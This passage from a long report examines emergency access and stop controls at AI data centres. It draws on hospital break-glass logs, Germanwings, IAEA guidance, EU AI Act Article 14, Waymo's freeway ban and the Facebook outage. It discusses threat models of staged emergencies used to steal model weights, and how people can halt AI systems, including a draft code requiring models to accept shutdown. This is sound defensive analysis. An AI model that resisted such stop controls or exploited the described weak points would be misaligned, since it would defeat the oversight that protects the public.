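It also made the log impractical to review. Even at one minute per patient, checking some 53,000 patients would take about 890 hours, or more than five people working full time for the month. Many of the stated reasons were standard phrases that gave little indication of why the person had needed the record. Someone snooping on a neighbour's record would have been hard to find among colleagues who used the same mechanism, and perhaps the same stock reason, to do their jobs.

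The figures more likely reflect normal permissions that were too narrow for the way patients move between departments than misuse by staff. They do not show misuse, because a log records who opened a record but seldom whether they should have. Røstad and Edsberg saw the logs as a starting point for finding regular needs that a hospital could build into normal access, reserving the exception for unusual cases. The study covered one system in one region two decades ago, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often hospitals break the glass today.

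Later work suggests that software can make the review more manageable. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), by Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre, used data from the University of Michigan Health System to look for the reason behind each access. For example, a patient's appointment with a doctor explained why that doctor had opened the record. The method could explain more than 94% of the accesses in the log, so reviewers could concentrate on the rest.

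That study covered record access in general, not only emergency overrides. Overrides may be harder to explain because they fall outside the normal pattern. An explanation also doesn't prove a good motive, since a doctor who has an appointment with the patient could still read more than she needs. An AI company could try the same approach by matching each use of an emergency account to a fire alarm, an injury report or a fault in a power cabinet, and reviewing logins with no matching event first.

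### The drug cabinet at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, prescribed the sedative Versed for a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about an upcoming scan. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into an automated drug cabinet. Versed did not appear because the cabinet was searching by generic name, and Versed's is midazolam.

Vaught used the cabinet's override, which gave her access to drugs that weren't on the patient's approved list. She typed the same two letters and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. The vial's cap carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent. She injected the drug and left. Staff found the patient unresponsive, and she later died.

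The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets safety conditions for hospitals treating Medicare patients, conducted the official investigation. In its 2018 report, CMS found that the nurse had failed to check that she had the right drug and had not monitored the patient after giving it. CMS also faulted the hospital because its policy did not specify how staff should monitor patients during and after such medication.

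Most of the evidence that overrides were routine comes from other sources. Vaught told Tennessee's nursing board that staff used them every day and could not get even a bag of fluids without one. Kaiser Health News reported in 2022 that this patient's care had involved at least 20 overrides in three days. A medication safety officer from the hospital testified at Vaught's trial that the cabinets had technical problems in 2017, but that the hospital had fixed them weeks before the patient died. A jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide in March 2022.

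Frequent overrides plausibly made the mistake easier, because a nurse who has dismissed the same kind of warning many times that week without harm learns little from the next one. The override was also meant for urgent needs, and a sedative before a scan was not an emergency. But routine overrides alone don't explain the patient's death. Vaught could have read the label after using the override, and monitoring might have saved the patient even after the injection.

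### What this means for emergency accounts

An AI company should treat frequent use of an emergency account as a fault in its normal permissions. Suppose an engineer uses the account every Friday because her own login does not cover the cooling pumps. Each use may be harmless, but the security team soon learns to ignore the alerts it triggers, and would mistake an intruder's use on a Friday for hers. If her own login covered the pumps, an alert would again signal something unusual.

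A large hospital has emergencies every hour, whereas a data hall may go years without a serious injury. An AI company can therefore expect almost no real uses of emergency access, apart from drills, and can have someone review each one afterward. But staff get little practice, and a password that nobody has tried for two years may have expired. The company has to test it, and should label those tests clearly in the log.

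The account should also give as little access as possible. At Vanderbilt, one override gave a nurse access to drugs with very different dangers. An account for cutting power should not also let someone copy model weights, change the list of authorised staff or erase the log. If the company needs emergency access to several of these functions, it can create a separate account for each, so that someone helping a burned colleague cannot expose the weights by mistake.

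Someone who bypasses a permission check in an emergency should still have to confirm that they have chosen the right equipment. If the technician is lying against cabinet 41 and her colleague, in a hurry, cuts the power to cabinet 14, she will still be touching live metal. The control panel can let him act without a normal login but still display the cabinet's number in large type for him to confirm, which takes about two seconds. He also needs a way to check that the metal is no longer live before he touches her, such as a voltage tester kept beside the panel.

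## When could opening access endanger more people than it saves?

A rule that safety always comes first could lead to more deaths than it prevents if an attacker staged the emergency and the door protected something that could kill many people. A guard answering an alarm from the technician's hall may have only a flashing light and a stranger's word for judging whether the emergency is real.

### The case against an absolute rule

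Most doors at an AI company protect property, so letting in an impostor might only cost the company money. The argument against an absolute rule applies to the few doors that protect lives. Suppose the hall holds a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon. A thief could retrain a stolen copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the company could not get it back.

A saboteur could endanger people without taking anything. For example, if hospitals used the model to decide which patients needed urgent care, a secret change to it could harm patients far away until somebody noticed.

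The guard can see the technician, but opening the door could endanger strangers in other cities who have no say in the decision. An absolute rule to put her safety first would have him open it without considering their lives.

Faking an emergency is also probably easier than breaking through interlocking doors, especially for an attacker as well funded as the one in the SL5 draft. If a company announced that it would open every door for any reported injury, the attacker would know to report a fake one.

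The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on protecting nuclear sites. Its guide to insider threats warns that an insider may set off an alarm to see when and how guards respond, or may try to enter a restricted area through an emergency door. The guide recommends that access rules cover both real and simulated emergencies. It also counts first responders with regular access to a site as potential insider threats, though it does not suggest turning them away.

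When a protective measure conflicts with safety, the guide calls for the solution that minimises the overall risk to workers and the public while maintaining sufficient security. The overall risk includes the risk to people outside as well as to the person in the hall, so this is not an absolute rule. But the advice is for people designing security measures, and a guard in a smoke-filled corridor could not use it to work out how much security is "sufficient".

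Someone can also cause a real emergency deliberately. In April 2026 police arrested a man suspected of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to AP's *Police arrest a suspect in a Molotov attack* (2026). The device set fire to an outside gate. Police also suspect the man of then going to OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn it down. If someone set fire to a data centre, the staff would need to get out as urgently as in an accidental fire. Evidence of an attack would justify posting more guards outside, but it would not justify keeping anyone in the building.

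### The arrest at OpenAI

Some attackers may already have a badge. On 9 October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, he was near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. EFE's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that prosecutors later alleged that his computer held recordings of dozens of OpenAI conversations and meetings, some containing possible trade secrets.

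*Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations and that prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. A judge released him on a $1 million bond in November. The allegations remain unproven, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

OpenAI reported the device to the FBI, put a camera in the room and fired the engineer, which is good evidence that it takes insider threats seriously. The case provides much less evidence about staged emergencies, because nobody alleges that he used one, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights. The case may even count slightly against the idea that insiders would fake a fire, because someone who can walk around the building every day has quieter options, and a fire alarm would bring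 guards.

### The cockpit door on Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet. About half a minute later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend. He kept the door locked and did not respond to calls from the cabin or air traffic controllers. The flight recorder picked up knocking and later violent blows on the door. Ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit the ground in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

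France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately, and that the medical certification system had failed to stop him from flying while he had a serious mental illness. The report's statement of causes also includes the cockpit door, because security requirements had made it strong enough to keep everyone out until the crash.

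Regulators required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, assuming that any threat would come from the cabin. They later adjusted the rules for dangers such as a sudden loss of cabin pressure or a pilot falling ill. They did not fully consider a pilot who wanted to keep the others out, and the investigators wrote that a door cannot address a risk that could come from both sides.

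BEA nevertheless did not recommend changing the door. It considered designs that would let the crew in from outside against the wishes of whoever was in the cockpit, but found that they would weaken security or add cost for little or no security benefit. One idea was to move the reinforced door back to enclose a lavatory so that pilots would no longer have to leave the secure area, but this would have taken a lavatory away from the passengers. BEA judged that attacks in flight were a greater threat than a repeat of this crash.

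An opponent of an absolute rule can cite that judgement, since BEA reached it after investigating a crash in which the co-pilot locked the captain out and 150 people died. But the crash is also evidence against any lock that nobody outside can override. An attacker already in a data hall could use its doors to keep the guards out in the same way.

An important difference is that the crew of an aircraft in flight cannot call for more guards, and a hijacker who gets into the cockpit can kill everyone on board within minutes. Someone who tricks his way into a data hall usually has to get out with what he came for, past guards who have had time to call the police. An AI company can therefore allow an override from outside that would be too dangerous on an aircraft.

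### Changing who is behind the door

Three days after the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2015) recommended that airlines reassess the risks of pilots leaving the cockpit and keep at least two authorised people there at all times, or take equivalent precautions. The recommendation did not change the door itself. When one pilot left, a flight attendant could enter the cockpit and, if necessary, open the door from the inside.

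BEA saw the benefit but warned that the rule could let another potentially dangerous person into the cockpit. It also noted that some earlier pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft with a second pilot beside them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, EASA loosened its advice in July 2016 and let each airline decide after its own risk assessment.

In May 2026 EASA changed its advice again. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restores having two authorised people in the cockpit as the preferred approach. It lists serious events from 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2024 that involved a pilot alone in the cockpit. It also cites experience in countries that require two people, including the United States, China and Japan, as evidence that the practice has not introduced risks greater than the danger of locking a pilot out. The recommendation is not binding, and a national authority may accept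 a different arrangement if the airline documents a risk assessment and shows that its own precautions are equally safe.

This experience is stronger evidence about illness than about attacks. Pilots fall ill often enough that the benefit of a second person can be seen in a decade of flights, but attackers would use the rule to reach the controls so rarely that a decade without an attack is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

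EASA gives the second person specific duties, including operating the door until the pilot returns and raising the alarm if the remaining pilot collapses. It also advises against choosing senior cabin crew, because passengers would need them in an emergency. An AI company that uses two-person integrity could likewise train both people to rescue each other and avoid choosing the shift manager, who may have to direct the response from outside.

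### An illustrative break-even calculation

The disagreement over an absolute rule can be expressed as a comparison of expected deaths. The calculation uses four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that someone is really in danger.
- *D* is the expected number of deaths from delay if someone is.
- *p* is the chance that an attacker staged the emergency.
- *H* is the expected number of added deaths if the emergency is staged and the guard opens the door.

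Keeping the door shut results in *qD* expected deaths and opening it results in *pH*, so opening is favoured when *qD* is greater. The probabilities *q* and *p* do not have to add up to 100%, because an alarm can be a malfunction, and an arsonist can stage an emergency that puts people in real danger.

Suppose a smoke alarm sounds and a caller reports that the technician has collapsed. The numbers here are invented. The guard's employer puts *q* at 50% and *D* at 0.4, so keeping the door shut results in 0.2 expected deaths. The table shows the expected deaths from opening it and the resulting choice.

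| Chance of a staged emergency (*p*) | *H* = 10 | *H* = 1,000 | *H* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001: open | 0.01: open | 1: keep shut |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01: open | 1: keep shut | 100: keep shut |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1: open | 10: keep shut | 1,000: keep shut |

If *H* is 10, the guard should open the door in every row. If *H* is 1,000, the answer depends on whether attackers stage one in 100,000 emergencies or one in 1,000, and no company has seen enough staged emergencies to know which rate is right.

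A very large but uncertain *H* makes the result unstable even when everyone agrees on *p*. Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000, and a security manager is 99% sure that *H* is 10 but allows a 1% chance that it is 100,000. The average *H* is about 1,010, almost all of it from the unlikely case. Opening the door would then cause about 1.01 expected deaths, so she would keep it shut. If she lowered the 1% to 0.1%, the average would fall to about 110 and the expected deaths to 0.11, and she would open it. The technician's life would depend on whether she guessed 1% or 0.1%, and no evidence could settle which is right.

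If *H* is large enough, the calculation favours keeping the door shut in almost any emergency. Suppose the technician will certainly die without help and the chance of a trick is one in a million. If *H* were 10 million, opening the door would lead to ten expected deaths, compared with one if it stayed shut. A company that believed this figure would have a bigger problem than its emergency rule, because it would be relying on a door to prevent a catastrophe when a battery fire could force it to admit hundreds of firefighters at any time.

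The rule also affects *p*. If the company opens the hall to anyone who reports an injury, attackers have more reason to stage one. They have less reason to do so if an open door gives them little chance of reaching the weights.

Letting people out and letting strangers in should be calculated separately, because *H* is far lower for letting people out. The case against an absolute rule therefore applies mainly to entry, and gives a company little reason to lock anyone in.

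### Settling the question before a fire

A guard cannot estimate these values during a fire. He doesn't know how often attackers stage emergencies, and he may not know what the model behind the door can do. His guess may also depend on what he fears being blamed for. If the company has dismissed guards for letting in strangers, he will probably overestimate *p*.

Estimating also takes time, and *D* rises in the meantime. A guard who already knows the rule can act at once, and can practise it with the fire service. Acting quickly helps in every real emergency, whereas judging case by case is better only when the guard correctly recognises an exception.

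An opponent of an absolute rule can accept all this and still object that a fast rule may be the wrong one. A company can partly answer this objection by doing the calculation for each door in advance, using a range of values for *p* and *H*. If opening the door is safer across the whole plausible range, the company can instruct guards to open it without asking. If not, the company can add an exception for something a guard could recognise on sight, such as armed people at the entrance.

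Even with months to plan, analysts cannot know how many people a stolen model would kill, so *H* remains uncertain, but they can change what an intruder could do once the door is open.

### Opening the door while locking the data

*H* is the chance that an intruder steals a usable copy of the weights through the open door, multiplied by the chance that someone then uses it in a mass attack and by the number of people the attack would kill. If these were 10%, 1% and one million, *H* would be 1,000. The company has little influence over the last two numbers, but good engineering can reduce the first. If it cut the chance of theft to 0.1%, *H* would fall to 10, and the guard should open the door in every row of the table.

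A facility can restrict access to its data at the moment it makes the door easier to open. If the model's weights are encrypted on the drives, a thief who takes a drive without the key cannot use them. While the model is running, though, the servers need the key and hold readable weights in memory, so locking the storage has to include clearing the memory.

In the technician's hall, the guard could press an emergency release that opens the inner door and alerts the security team. The release would also signal a key server in another building, which would stop issuing keys and order the machines in the hall to erase their keys and readable weights. The paramedics could walk in during the erasure. Ideally, the racks would contain only scrambled data by the time anyone reached them.

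The release must open the door without waiting for the key server to confirm that the data is locked. If the server had crashed, requiring that confirmation would trap the technician inside. The release should also tell the guards whether the keys are gone, so that they know how closely to watch the racks.

Guards at the exits provide a further check as a compensating measure, a temporary protection that replaces a suspended control. In its guide to physical protection, the IAEA lists extra guards as an example and suggests that sites document and approve such measures in advance. It also calls for plans that keep physical protection working during medical emergencies and natural disasters, and for access systems that help account for everyone. A headcount at the assembly point can therefore show the fire crew who is missing and the security team who should not be there. Guards can also check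 bags there once people are safe. The technician should go straight to hospital, with a guard in the ambulance if necessary.

### What that design costs

Withdrawing the keys stops the model. If hospitals depend on it, the company may need a second copy running at another site, which costs money and gives thieves another target. A saboteur could also set off the release just to interrupt the service. The company can limit interruptions by responding in steps. For example, a smoke alarm might block all copying of weights, and the system would withdraw the keys only if someone without clearance entered the hall. Waiting until then leaves less time to clear the memory, so the company would have to measure how long clearing takes and compare it with the time needed to walk from the door to the nearest rack.

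The equipment may not respond as planned. A server damaged by fire might never receive the order to erase its memory, and the SL5 draft acknowledges that commercial chips do not yet meet its requirements for resisting physical attack. Until they do, a company would have to demonstrate the reduction from 10% to 0.1% through testing before relying on it to declare the door safe to open.

Encryption does little against sabotage, so before restarting the model, staff would also have to inspect the hall for damage and hidden devices and replace any exposed keys. That could take far longer than the rescue. The company also needs a protected backup of the keys, because losing the only copy would make its weights unreadable.

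Dual authorisation is well suited to restoring the keys. Once the technician is out, nobody's life usually depends on restarting the model within minutes, so two people have time to confirm that the emergency is over. If patients do depend on it, the second site has to handle the model's workload in the meantime.

Exit guards are expensive and fallible. An insider among 200 people leaving in a hurry could hide a small drive, and a careful search of everyone might take hours in the cold. Guards posted too close to a battery fire could be injured or killed. A company that relies on guards has to decide in advance whom they may search and choose assembly points far enough from the building.

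Despite these drawbacks, the design is better than keeping the door shut, because it also protects the weights in accidents. In a real fire, strangers will enter and walls may come down, whatever the rule is. A company prepared only for impostors would have nothing to protect its data when real firefighters arrived.

### Analysing safety and security together

The interlocking doors, the key server and the evacuation plan may each work well and still conflict. Joint analysis is meant to find such conflicts before construction. The IAEA advises nuclear sites to consider physical protection and safety together as early as possible, starting with the choice of site and the layout, partly because early design can avoid conflicts that would be expensive to fix later.

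*Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC TR 63069, 2019) explains how industrial plants can apply the IEC 62443 security standards together with IEC 61508, which covers functional safety, or equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe. The report treats the safety and security assessments as parts of one higher-level assessment that analyzes the trade-offs between them. It also covers preparing for and handling incidents.

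At an AI company, the safety team might list "nobody can reach an injured person" as a danger, and the security team might list "an intruder reaches the servers". Working separately, one team would ask for a door that is easier to open and the other for one that is harder to open. In a joint assessment, someone has to decide how the same door will behave in both cases, and might choose a door that opens while the system erases the servers' cryptographic keys. The teams also need to agree on vocabulary, because IEC notes that even "safety" and "security" have different meanings in different documents. IEC TR 63069 is a technical report that gives guidance and sets no requirements, so a company could follow it and still make a poor trade-off.

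In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March presentation published by an MIT research group, Comer and Young (2026) used another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to design an AI data centre that could withstand an attack by a nation-state. STPA begins with the losses an organisation wants to prevent and works back to the commands and controls that could cause them. Comer and Young first described the data centre's processes, then removed every step and feature the centre did not need, and defined how the remaining controls had to behave.

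Their presentation leaves out fire and rescue, but the method can include them if the list of losses contains a death on site as well as a stolen model. An analyst using STPA would then ask how the command to unlock the technician's door could cause a loss:

- If nobody gives the command, she stays inside without help.
- If someone gives it in a staged emergency, an intruder gets in.
- If it comes too late, she may already have brain damage.
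- If the door locks again too soon, it could trap the rescuers, and if it stays open too long, anyone could follow them in.

The last two problems are easy to miss in an argument about whether safety or security comes first, because they concern timing.

Comer and Young's design choices also affect rescue. They chose a data centre that can tolerate delays and run intermittently, so withdrawing the keys would be much less disruptive because nobody would depend on constant service. They also chose to keep very few people on site, which would expose fewer people to electrical faults but make anyone hurt more likely to be alone. They chose to have no networking, which would rule out an ordinary remote connection to a key server, so the emergency release might need a dedicated wire or a key store inside the building. They say that agreeing on strategy early led to quick results, comparing two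 days with two months, but offer no data to support the comparison.

In a research project on how aviation security measures affect safety, EASA studied more than 15 threat scenarios with bow-tie diagrams. Each diagram puts a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, with the barriers that should stop each cause or consequence drawn in between. EASA identified the risk that a reinforced cockpit door poses when a pilot is incapacitated, and found that keeping two people in the cockpit can reduce it.

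When regulators refined the cockpit door rules before 2015, they considered incapacitated pilots but not a pilot who would use the door against his own crew. A team analysing an AI hall could make the same mistake if it assumed that everyone with a badge was trustworthy, or that everyone asking to come in was an attacker. It should work through the technician's emergency at least twice, once with a real injury and an honest colleague, and once with the colleague as the thief.

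## Who should be able to stop an AI system without normal authorisation?

Anyone close enough to see a machine hurting someone should be able to stop it without a badge or a password. This is harder to justify when the stop affects more places, because a person who halts a model at several sites may cut off hospitals she knows nothing about. "Stopping an AI system" can mean at least four actions, and a company needs a rule for each.

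### Four kinds of stop

Cutting power to a room removes the current from everything the switch controls. This protects people who are touching live metal, such as the technician, and the rescuers who need to touch her. It also stops every server in the room and may shut off the ventilation. If a fail-safe lock shares the same supply, the door unlocks too, so a thief who could reach a switch outside the hall might use it to get in.

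Stopping a machine protects people within its reach, such as a worker pinned by a robot arm. The arm stops moving while the model that directs it keeps running, so nobody else loses the service. Stopping the arm can still hurt someone if it drops a heavy load or goes rigid with the worker underneath. In a laboratory, a chemical mixture might overheat once its stirrer stops.

Halting one AI service protects the people who rely on its output, even those far from the servers. Suppose a service that calculates drug doses for one hospital starts recommending ten times the right amount. Halting it prevents more bad recommendations, while other customers keep using the same model. But it doesn't help patients who have already been given a wrong dose, and doctors then have to calculate doses by hand, perhaps with too few staff on the ward.

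Halting a model at several sites makes sense when the fault is in the model itself and any copy may endanger someone. The company would end every service that uses the model in every data centre it controls, though this would not stop a stolen copy. Halting the model this way could protect far more people than the other stops, but it would also cut off hospitals whose services were working properly.

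### The power switch in a data hall

Under PE-10, a control in the NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on, an organisation must be able to shut off power to a system or its individual components in an emergency. It must put the switches within reach of authorised staff and protect them from unauthorised use, but it chooses the equipment and locations. Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff* lists the control for moderate- and high-impact systems, so an SL5 site that adopted NIST's high baseline would need such a switch.

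Older versions of PE-10 put more emphasis on the safety of the person using the switch. An early text, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, required that staff be able to cut power to a faulty component without endangering themselves by approaching it. Revision 4 called for "safe and easy access for personnel", according to STIG Viewer's *PE-10 EMERGENCY SHUTOFF*. The current Revision 5 refers to access for authorised personnel. The guard outside the technician's hall might have counted as personnel under Revision 4, but Revision 5 covers him only if the company has authorised him.

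The company can fix this by authorising more people, since PE-10 neither limits their number nor requires a login. It could authorise everyone it admits to the hall, along with the guards and any fire crew.

A switch inside the hall does not help the colleague, who is outside. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is more specific about location. Its version, given in Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)*, puts labelled and covered switches near more than one exit from the computer area, so if a fire blocks one switch, people can use another. The wording does not specify which side of the door the switches should be on. An operator could add one at the guard desk so that the guard could cut the power before anyone went in.

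Pressing the button normally trips the circuit breakers that feed the room, but it also has to disconnect the backup supply. NIST explains that an uninterruptible power supply uses stored energy, such as batteries, to take over almost instantly when the mains fails. A switch that cut only the mains would leave the technician's cabinet live. NIST also warns that a sudden loss of power to some equipment could injure or kill people, so the company has to check what else is on the circuit before it installs the switch.

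Not every data hall has a room-wide switch. The US National Electrical Code generally requires one only where the designer uses its special wiring rules for computer rooms. Designers who worry about accidental shutdowns can follow the ordinary rules instead and leave the switch out.

Someone could mistake a shutdown switch for the door release or knock it with a ladder. If a company has ten halls with two switches each, and people press each switch by mistake once in 20 years, it would have one accidental shutdown a year. It might need a switch to save someone only once in a decade. A hinged cover is better than the lock a manager might want after a few shutdowns, because lifting the cover takes a second and finding a key could take longer than the technician has.

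A mistaken stop also does less harm when it shuts down less equipment. With a separate switch for each row of cabinets, the technician's colleague could free her while the rest of the hall kept running. If he was unsure which row to cut, he could still use the room-wide switch.

### Emergency stops on machines

The machinery industry designs emergency stops around the people who might need them. The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines an emergency stop as a function that a person can trigger with a single action. It must work at all times and override the machine's other functions in every operating mode. Typing a password and then pressing a button takes at least two actions, so requiring a login before the stop is hard to reconcile with that definition.

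IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a company that makes emergency-stop switches, quotes the standard's requirement that stops be directly accessible and safe to use for the operator and "others who could need to actuate them". For the worker under the robot arm, those others would include a visiting contractor standing beside her without a login. The button is red, any background is yellow, and there are preferably no words on it, because someone who cannot read a label might hesitate. A hand-operated stop should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor, but a worker pinned against a bench may not be able to reach it. The risk assessment can require further stops, for example at entrances or wherever people load the machine.

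ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without first considering the effects. This is realistic for a robot arm because engineers can work out the effects beforehand. They decide how hard the arm should brake and whether a magnet has to stay on to hold its load. The stop must not interfere with freeing a trapped person, so the engineers also have to provide a way to move the arm off that person.

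An AI company cannot promise the same for a model that serves hundreds of hospitals unless somebody has worked out what happens at each hospital when the model stops. Otherwise, the person at the control would have to consider the effects, and would probably know too little to do so.

IDEC also quotes a rule that each button should normally stop the whole machine. The rule lets designers divide linked machinery into sections if stopping everything could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, but anyone standing at a button must then be able to tell which section it stops. An AI company could label its halt commands in the same way, so that an engineer who meant to stop one hospital's service would not halt the model everywhere.

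To prevent accidental use, ISO prefers to keep the button away from busy routes and accepts a protective collar only when other measures are impractical, whereas FedRAMP calls for a cover on every room switch. The difference is reasonable because pressing the button by accident stops one machine, while pressing the room switch might stop hundreds of servers. A laboratory could have an exposed red button on the robot arm and a covered power switch by the door.

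### What EU law requires

Two EU laws require stop controls, but neither settles who may use them without a credential.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Under paragraph 4(e), the provider must supply the system so that the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" can halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. If a hospital assigns one nurse to oversee the software, she must therefore have a stop control. The Act does not require one for the nurse working beside her, but it does not prevent the hospital from giving one to both.

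Article 14 also requires that the same people be able to disregard or reverse the system's output in any particular case. If the software puts a patient with chest pain at the back of the queue, the overseeing nurse can move him to the front without stopping the software. This protects him immediately, and the other patients keep whatever benefit it brings.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legislation database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as the hospital software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A model in the technician's hall would not count as high-risk just because it was powerful.

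The amending law also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), to apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (originally 14 January, according to IBF Solutions). It will cover the robot arm, but not ordinary servers.

The regulation's safety annex requires most machines to have emergency stops that people can identify clearly and reach quickly. The stop must be available at all times, whatever mode the machine is in, and must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks. It must also be able to stop linked machines if leaving them running would be dangerous. The annex does not specify who must be able to reach the control.

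It allows a manufacturer to restrict some of the machine's functions to certain categories of operator, but the emergency stop overrides every operating mode. This suggests that a manufacturer could require a login to change the arm's speed but would find it hard to justify requiring one for the stop. ISO's phrase about others who could need the button is clearer than anything in either law.

The annex also requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a dangerous situation. A lost network connection must not prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the command. If the arm receives its stop signal from a server in another city, the designer must make sure it also stops when that server is unreachable.

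### Microsoft's authorised person

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

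In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*.

Both statements mainly concern whether a model can be stopped at all, which matters when the halt depends on software. A circuit breaker works regardless of how the model responds to a shutdown command. Like Article 14, Nadella's position gives authorised people the power to stop a system, so it would help the pinned worker only if the company had authorised whoever was standing next to her. A company could follow both his principle and ISO's standard by authorising anyone near a machine, in advance, to stop it.

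### How police and firefighters stop a driverless car

Driverless cars are AI systems that people outside the operating company sometimes need to stop on a public road. A police officer has no login to the company's software, and the car may have no driver to respond to a hand signal.

California law connects the officer to someone who has access. The state statute published by FindLaw requires each car to have a two-way voice device that lets nearby emergency officials reach a remote human operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The text on Counsel Stack also sets a 30-second limit for reaching an operator who monitors all the autonomous vehicles on public roads. An official could reach that operator without standing next to a car.

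The official needs no company credential, but the operator still controls what happens next. This is harder to abuse than a button on the door, since the operator has to know the car's situation and can question a suspicious caller. It is also slower, and it fails if the car loses its connection. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) partly addresses these problems by requiring companies to give first responders access to manual override systems.

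The statute covers moving a car as well as stopping it because a stationary car can be a hazard. Immobilising a car that is blocking the entrance to a fire station, for example, makes matters worse. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that Waymo's robotaxis have shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. Article 14 requires other systems to reach a safe state, which for a car often means being at the side of the road or on the next street.

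The DMV approved its new regulations in April 2026 and is phasing some of them in. They let local emergency officials order many cars away at once by electronically closing an area, for example around a burning building. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, and no more may enter until the incident is over. The DMV can also restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive.

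### The freeway restriction on Waymo

The DMV imposed this kind of restriction on Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

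A voice link that meets California's 30-second limit is of little use to an officer whose car is alongside a moving robotaxi, because at 65 miles an hour a car covers almost 900 metres in that time. The footage suggests that people need a way to stop a fast machine without first talking to someone, or that the machine has to recognise a police signal by itself. It does not show that the link failed, since the officer may never have tried it.

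On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all its markets the same day, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The same driving software stayed in use for rides on city streets and for freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

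Restarting will take much longer. The DMV will lift the restriction only after Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem, and CBS News reports that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It wants this proof because the November incidents happened after earlier corrections. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and later resumed.

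The stop may also cause injuries. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that were true on freeways, passengers who switched to ordinary cars would be in more danger. The figure is the company's own and covers all its driverless miles, so it does not establish how safe the freeway service was. A crash rate for passengers is also weak evidence of the risk to road workers standing in a closed lane.

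### Facebook's outage in October 2021

A remote stop command works only while the network is working. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone at Facebook issued a command to check the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres, and it disconnected all of them. *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), by Facebook's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, explains that the company had a tool for blocking such mistakes, but a bug let the command through. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours.

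Engineers could not reach the data centres over the network, and many of their internal tools had failed, so Facebook sent people to the buildings. Security measures then slowed them down, because activating the procedures that let engineers in and allowed them to work on the servers took extra time. Janardhan wrote that the sites are hard to get into and that the equipment is hard to modify even for someone standing in front of it. The *New York Times* reported that some employees elsewhere could not enter company buildings because their badges had stopped working.

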